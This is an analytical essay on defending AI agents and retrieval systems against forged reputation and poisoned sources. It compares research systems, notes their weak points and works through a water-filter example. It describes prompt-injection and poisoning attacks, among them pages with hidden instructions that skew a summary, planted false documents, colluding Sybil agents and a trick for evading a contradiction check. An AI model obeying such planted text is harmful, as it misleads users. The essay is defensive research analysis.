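AgentRank-UC tries to measure quality more directly. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, proposed that agents report how often they called another agent, how often it succeeded, and how good, slow, costly or risky its work was. Software runs one PageRank-style calculation on usage and another on competence, then combines them:

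score ∝ usage^p × competence^(1 − p)

When p is 0.5, an agent with 64% of the usage rank and 1% of the competence rank gets the same score as an agent with 4% of the usage rank and 16% of the competence rank. Fake agents that call one another thousands of times therefore gain little if their competence rank stays low.

In a simulation of 100 agents, a clique of five to ten mediocre agents kept calling one another. AgentRank-UC gave the clique substantially less rank than a usage-only ranking did. But the clique inflated only its usage, and the simulation recorded the results of its work truthfully. A real clique could also falsely report that its members had done excellent work for one another.

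Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest signing reports and randomly auditing 1% to 5% of the relationships between agents. Some audits would compare the caller's count of calls with the other agent's count, which wouldn't help if both agents belonged to the same party.

Their mathematical guarantee is also weak. If the usage calculation follows links 85% of the time and fakes hold 10% of the starting trust, fakes could hold up to 86.5% of the usage rank without violating the guarantee. Most of the simulations gave every agent equal starting trust, which makes the ranking symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's first result applies to it. Giving verified agents more starting trust would avoid this but would require someone to verify them.

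### Tying agents to a person or firm

Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent to a verified principal, the person or organization responsible for it, and giving each person at most one root credential. A reputation system could then ignore endorsements between agents with the same principal. In the example with four identities, it would ignore the three good reports.

No widely trusted issuer of such credentials exists yet, and nobody can make every agent on the open internet carry one. Checks based on official documents, phone numbers or credit cards are also hard to scale. Ramji and colleagues object that a credential showing who somebody is doesn't show whether their service is good.

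An attacker could also pay people to lend their credentials, just as sellers hire people to write fake product reviews. But each fake endorsement would then require another person's cooperation, rather than only a new account and a fraction of a cent.

The main objection to the proposal is privacy, because it lets other agents see which agents belong to the same principal. Someone whose agents ask about an illness, look for a new job and order groceries may not want sellers to link the three agents. If the link were on a public blockchain, anyone who learned who owned one agent could look up the others, and that person couldn't erase the record.

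A marketplace can stop Sybil ratings without knowing owners' names if it can tell whether two agents have the same owner. An issuer could give each person a different pseudonym for each marketplace, so that a marketplace could count that person once but couldn't link them to accounts elsewhere. However, a fraudster banned from one marketplace could start again in another, and victims couldn't find out who was responsible unless the issuer kept a record of real names.

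## Which defenses carry over to AI agents

The forgers in these cases made very different things, but most spent little and relied on a real source to spread their forgeries.

| Case | What was forged | Cost | Where leakage entered | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link farms | Pages and the links between them | Almost nothing per page | Blog comments, honey pots | Thousands of pages with identical link counts |
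| J.C. Penney | Recommendations on 2,015 pages | Unknown | The bought links themselves | Links to dresses on unrelated sites |
| *Cell Transplantation* | Citations | About $2.50 each in one review | Journals already in the index | A tip and a table of citations between journals |
| Toaster hoax | An inventor | A student's spare time | A newspaper, then books and official websites | A doctored photo |
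| Zhemao's history | Articles, references and supporting accounts | Ten years of work | Other editors' trust | Footnotes that led to the wrong papers |
| Pravda network | Agreement among dozens of sites | Unknown | Links from news sites and Wikipedia | A French government agency |
| Paid posts | Agreement among 13 posts | $14 | The platforms' standing in AI search | Nothing: researchers bought them |
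| Forged graph relations | Facts about real things | About 100 words per question | The real names in the text | Nothing: researchers planted them |
| ERC-8004 ratings | Customers | 5.5 cents or less each | None needed | Reviewers' accounts with a common funder |

Forgeries were usually exposed by details the forger didn't need to get right. Penney's links raised its rank even on a page about nuclear engineering, and the toaster story spread without anyone looking closely at the photo. The SpamRank paper, from the *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, explained that spammers have limited budgets and spend nothing on structure that doesn't raise a page's score. It added that no link-based method could tell a full replica of the web from the original. Cheng and Friedman's proof about copied networks shows the same limit for reputation scores. Detection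 therefore depends on features that a forger can't afford to copy.

### What changes when the reader is an agent

Language models have made some of that structure very easy to fake. A forger can use one to write a hundred product reviews, each with its own style and details. But a model can't give an account ten years of history, make strangers pay for a service or put a mention into a book printed before the hoax began. Text is therefore much weaker evidence than it used to be, while evidence that depends on time, money or other people's actions has weakened less.

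An agent also gives its user one answer instead of a list. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, point out that a manipulative page takes up only one place in a list of search results but can change everything the user reads in a summary. In their example, three sources warn people in Paris to stay indoors because of severe weather, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions to the model. The summary may recommend the park and leave out the weather warnings, which a person reading a list would have seen.

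Two other differences favor the defender. An agent can open a cited document, a court record or a company register in seconds, which few human readers bother to do. Search engines have also usually removed some spam before the agent sees the results. This filtering helps mainly against new pages, and much less against a new comment in a thread that already ranks well.

### Seeded trust

TrustRank worked because people chose the seeds and because good pages seldom link to bad ones. The documents an agent fetches may not link to one another at all, so trust needs another path. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, let it spread through agreement. In their system, TrustPropRAG, a small language model compares every pair of documents and records whether they support or contradict each other. Documents from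 the same source also count as supporting each other. People rate some of the documents, and the software then chooses a trust score t between 0 and 1 for every document so as to minimize the sum of three terms:

- w(tᵢ − tⱼ)² for each pair that agrees
- w(tᵢ + tⱼ − 1)² for each pair that conflicts
- (tᵢ − yᵢ)² for each rated document

Here w is the confidence in the relation, and y is close to 1 for a document rated reliable and close to 0 for one rated unreliable. The first term gives agreeing documents similar scores. The second gives conflicting documents scores that add up to about 1, so they can't both score highly.

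Li and Chen tested this on 300 questions from each of three collections, with planted false documents for half the questions. True documents made up 38% to 57% of the top five without the system and 77% to 96% with it. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG answered 31% of questions correctly. Using the ratings without spreading them raised this to 36%, and spreading them raised it to 49%.

The researchers gave the system a lot of help, though. They rated 30% of the documents for it, using their knowledge of which ones they had planted. In two of the collections they also invented the source groups, and no group mixed true and false documents, so one rating could reveal whether a whole group was true or false. Without those groups, accuracy was 44%. The system still helped when 40% of the ratings were wrong, but those errors were random. Li and Chen expect real ratings to come from signals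 such as users' thumbs-up and clicks, and someone with enough Sybil identities could make all the errors favor one product.

Agreement is also easier to forge than a link from a good page. A spammer gains nothing under TrustRank by linking to good pages, but a planted document can gain trust here by repeating true facts from good documents, much as a honey pot uses useful content to attract links. If the document agrees with three documents whose scores are fixed at 1 and contradicts a fourth, the formula with equal weights gives it a score of 0.75.

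Comparing every pair of documents limits the method to fairly small collections. Building the graph for 1,037 documents took 18 minutes. At the same speed per pair, a million would take about 32 years.

A search engine's ranking can take the place of hand-picked seeds. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that forgers find it hard to reach the top results because search engines have fought spam for more than twenty years. Their system works in four steps:

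1. The model answers the question from each document separately.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. Software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model writes the final answer from that set.

This version uses rank only to break ties, so the choice depends mostly on the majority. If documents 1, 2 and 3 form one of the largest sets and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another, the system uses documents 1, 2 and 3. Shen and colleagues proved that the chosen set will very probably contain no planted documents if there are enough documents, the forger controls at most a fifth of them, and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes.

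In one test of ReliabilityRAG, the last of ten documents was replaced with a false one. On questions about current events, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, was 17% with ordinary RAG and 70% with ReliabilityRAG. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. A second version, for longer lists, samples documents according to rank, so it depends more on the search engine's ranking. The planted document entered the final set for under 1% of questions when it was last of 50, but for 61% when it was first.

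The attacks were generic, with the same false passage repeated ten times in a document. Shen and colleagues also tried to get past the contradiction check with a document that told the model to answer "A or B", where A was true and B was false. The system selected that document more often when it ranked first, but accuracy didn't fall because the model often gave the true answer.

The limit of one fifth is a bigger problem. Only 26% of the documents fetched for the current-events questions contained the right answer. If the others give no answer, then for every ten documents, two planted ones are up against fewer than three correct ones on average. In a data void, or on a subject that one party has filled with copies, the planted documents are the majority, and ReliabilityRAG would keep them and discard the correct ones.

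### Detecting abnormal patterns

An agent that has fetched ten pages can't see most of the links, payments or citations around them, so the search engine, journal index or registry with data on the whole network has to look for odd patterns and pass on what it finds.

Even with data on the whole network, tests such as CIDRE and spam mass flagged honest groups along with suspicious ones. An abnormal pattern is therefore a good reason to examine a source more closely rather than reject it automatically.

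Detection based on text patterns alone is even weaker. When Zhang and colleagues tested detectors of improbable wording on recommendations planted for research agents, the detectors did little better than guessing. A burst of near-identical posts may remain a useful sign of manipulation for a while, because sellers save effort by reusing text, but a seller can have a model vary the posts and spread them over several weeks.

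### Collapsing sources with one origin

Showing a model one report from each chain of copies works only if software can recognize the copies, but rewording hides them from text matching. An older method looks for shared mistakes, which can survive rewording.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) starts from the observation that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two sources may each find the right answer independently, but if they give the same wrong answer, they have probably copied.

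Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time and each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources are both right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer only 0.2²/100, or 0.04%, of the time. If one source copies 80% of its answers from the other, they share a wrong answer about 16% of the time. A shared wrong answer therefore multiplies the odds that one source copies from the other by 400. A shared right answer multiplies those odds by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5.

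If two sources agree on eight facts and disagree on two, the chance that one copied the other depends on whether the shared facts are correct. From an initial 20%, it falls to 4% if all eight are correct and rises to 93% if one is wrong.

To use this, software has to identify the wrong answers, which in turn requires identifying the sources that copied. The method therefore estimates which sources copied from which, recounts the votes with less weight for the copies, and repeats both steps until the results settle. It can also estimate each source's accuracy and give more accurate sources more weight.

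Dong and colleagues compared ways of working out who wrote 1,263 computer science books from the listings of 877 online bookstores, then checked 100 of the books against their covers. Counting every bookstore equally gave the right authors for 71 of the 100. Allowing for copying between bookstores raised this to 83, and also accounting for source accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89. Being copied a lot was not a sign of quality. Counting only the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most got 58% right.

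In one simulation, groups of liars faced 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. If the liars copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them couldn't change a single answer. But six could if they copied only half their values and picked the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four could get one lie accepted if they were accurate about everything else, though getting five lies accepted took more than 700 liars.

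The method suits databases better than a handful of web pages, because it needs many facts that the same sources all cover. Ten pages about one product may share only a few facts. A forger can also use a language model to vary the unimportant details from page to page, which is roughly how the six liars succeeded.

Ownership is a better clue when an agent can find it, for example in a company register, a site's legal notice or the account that funded a reviewer.

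### Discounting text that strangers can add

Nofollow worked as far as it did because blog software could mark the links that visitors posted, and search engines could ignore those links without ignoring the page. But an agent reads the text that visitors post, and a short search extract often doesn't show who wrote it.

In 2005, in the same proceedings as SpamRank, Gilad Mishne, David Carmel and Ronny Lempel proposed another way to catch comment spam. They compared the vocabulary of a blog post, a comment and the page the comment linked to. Spammers wrote for crawlers rather than people, so a comment on a personal diary might link to an adult site. The same kind of mismatch exposed Penney. But an agent retrieves text that fits the question, so a recommendation planted for it will usually be on topic, and comparing vocabularies would not flag it.

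A developer can instead give each type of source a fixed weight. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a hand-chosen weight, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A forum comment with a relevance of 0.90 then scores 0.36, less than the 0.38 for a peer-reviewed paper with a relevance of 0.40.

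The researchers tested the weights on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which they had planted. The relevant share of the top five documents rose from 48% to 72%. The planted share fell only from 32% to 28%, or from an average of 1.6 documents to 1.4, and it rose on two questions. They suggest that on those two questions the weights pushed out honest documents of low-rated types, which made room for planted ones.

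This was also an easy test, because every planted document was truthfully labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. When the researchers gave planted documents better labels, the documents became harder to suppress. A real forger would get a better label by renting a page on a newspaper's site or setting up something that looks like a research institute. These weights improved the results in general but were a poor defense against anyone trying to get past them.

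Blocking open platforms altogether remains an option for questions where first-hand experience counts for little.

### Penalties and rewards

Penalties don't deter forgers who use disposable accounts, because they have nothing to lose. An answer system can take the milder step of leaving out sources that haven't earned trust.

Jiang and colleagues built a system on this principle, called Truthful Text Summarization. It divides the sources into two groups at random, drafts a summary of each group and breaks each draft into separate claims. It judges the sources in one group on the claims from the other, so no source can choose the claims that decide its own score. A model records whether each source supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The score for a pair of sources is:

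how often they take the same position on the same claim − how often one's position on a claim matches the other's position on a different claim

The subtraction removes agreement that doesn't depend on the claims. Two sources that contradict everything match 100% of the time in both parts, so they score 0. Two accurate sources that face equal numbers of true and false claims match 100% of the time in the first part and about 50% in the second, so they score about 0.5. The system leaves out any source whose average score is below 0.06.

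Ordinary summaries gave the right answer 25% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. Keeping only claims that most sources supported raised those figures to 39% and 38%, and the new system's summaries reached 72% and 77%. The full process cost about seven cents per question.

But the test favored the defense. Each question had seven sources: four good ones, a very short correct one, a deceptive one and one with hidden instructions. A model wrote the four good sources by paraphrasing a single correct reference answer, so they agreed because they had the same origin. Four paraphrases of a false answer might have earned the same reward.

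The colluders in a separate test were also weak, because all four contradicted every claim, and the subtraction cancels that behavior. A competent colluder would agree with the truth on most claims and lie about one. The researchers' proof that sources benefit from honesty assumes that, given whether a claim is true, sources take their positions independently, but colluders coordinate theirs.

The fixed cutoff could also exclude honest sources. If 90% of the claims are true, fully accurate sources that each cover half the claims average only 0.045 under the researchers' formula. Jiang and colleagues suggest adjusting the cutoff to the subject.

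### Checking the claim itself

All the defenses so far judge a source by its connections, its type or its agreement with others. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) instead judged sources by whether their facts were right. They worked at Google, where 16 programs had extracted 2.8 billion statements from the web, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

The calculation is circular, like PageRank, because a source counts as accurate if its statements are probably true, and a statement counts as probably true if accurate sources make it. The system starts with a default accuracy of 80%, or an estimate based on the fact database Freebase, and repeats the calculation. It also has to distinguish a page's mistakes from those of the programs that extract its statements. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but extraction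 errors produce 12 votes for each. The system recovers the right answer by estimating how reliable each program is.

The researchers scored 119 million pages this way, and the scores were almost uncorrelated with PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also manually checked 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

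A forger could build a good score by publishing easy facts. Twelve of the 100 checked sites had earned good scores largely with trivial statements, such as that a Hindi film is in Hindi. The system also couldn't detect copying across billions of pages, so a lie copied often enough could count as true and lower the scores of sites that gave the correct fact.

A language model can check a claim against its own memory, but this makes it resist true updates as well as false claims. When Metales and colleagues showed models three copies of a false claim that contradicted a known fact, phi4's acceptance rate rose from 7% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. The models accepted true updates to known facts slightly less often, at 20% and 11%.

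The better check is to look for evidence outside the chain of reports. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread across many sources. An agent that found the bankruptcy story today could look for a court filing. Yifan similarly exposed Zhemao's invented history by opening the papers cited in Zhemao's footnotes.

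This condition holds better for agents than it did for people, since looking now takes little effort. It fails when no primary source exists, as with most matters of taste, or when the only primary source is the party making the claim. The agent also has to judge what it finds, and models often missed impossible statistics unless someone asked about them directly. TrustPropRAG, ReliabilityRAG and the other two recent systems used only the documents they received, so their results don't show how much opening primary sources would help.

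| Defense | What made it work | Does that hold for an agent? | What tests show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded trust | People chose the seeds, and good sources rarely vouched for bad ones | Yes, if trust spreads through real endorsements. Agreement is easier to forge | 77–96% of the top five documents were true, up from 38–57%, when the researchers supplied correct labels for 30% of documents |
| Abnormal patterns | Forgers skipped structure that didn't raise their score | Partly. The search engine or registry sees the network, but the agent doesn't | Good at finding candidates, with many false alarms |
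| Collapsing sources | Copies kept the same words or mistakes, or owners left a trail | Yes for plain copies, much less for separately written pages | Models accepted 10 to 24 points fewer copied lies, but colluding sources got through |
| Discounting strangers' text | Sites knew which text came from visitors | Only if the labels are right | The planted share of the top five fell from 32% to 28%, with truthful labels |
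| Penalties and exclusion | The forger had something to lose | For companies, but not for disposable accounts | Exclusion raised accuracy from 16–25% to 72–77% when two of seven sources were bad |
| Checking the claim | Independent evidence existed | Yes, and checking is cheaper | Accuracy scores found good sites that PageRank missed. The recent tests didn't include primary sources |

### Ten pages about a water filter

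An invented example shows how the defenses work together. A user asks whether a water filter jug removes 99% of lead, as its maker claims. The agent fetches ten pages. Six are review sites that share an owner, two are comments in an old forum thread, one is a shop's product page, and one is a test by a consumer magazine. The first nine support the claim, but the magazine found that the jug removed 70%.

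Suppose, as in the earlier example of copied reports, that the claim starts with a 10% chance of being true and each independent report supporting it multiplies the odds by 4. A report against it divides them by 4.

| Step | Supporting reports left | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Count every page | 9 | 99.99% |
| Seeded trust | 4 | 88% |
| Abnormal patterns | 4 | 88% |
| Collapse shared origins | 3 | 64% |
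| Discount the forum comments | 1 | 10% |

The order matters because an agent that started by looking for the largest group of pages that agree, as ReliabilityRAG does, would keep the nine pages and discard the magazine's test.

Seeded trust removes five of the review sites because no trusted site leads to them. The sixth survives because its owner bought a link from a newspaper. The forum and the shop are well-known sites, so their pages survive too.

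The six review sites all appeared in the same week, which is suspicious, but a product launch can produce the same pattern. The agent removes nothing at this step and looks more closely at the remaining review site.

That site and the shop both say the filter lasts 120 days, while the jug's manual says 60. The shared mistake suggests they used the same promotional text, so the agent counts them as one source. Without trusted seeds, the agent could have counted the six review sites as one source because they share an owner, and ended up with the same three reports.

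The agent then gives the two forum comments no weight. The commenters could be honest customers, but customers usually have no way to measure lead. If the question were about how the water tastes, the agent might reasonably use their comments.

Penalties don't help with this answer. A search engine could later demote the six review sites, but it should be careful about demoting the jug's maker unless it knows the maker created the sites, because a rival could have done it.

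The agent now has one report on each side, and the claim is no more likely than it was at the start. Removing the false support hasn't shown that the claim is false, so the agent looks up the jug in the public register of an organization that certifies water filters. If the entry covers chlorine but not lead, the agent can tell the user that it found no independent evidence for the 99% figure and that the one independent test contradicts it. If the entry covers lead, the agent should compare the two test methods, because the claim may be true even though one owner produced most of the pages supporting it.
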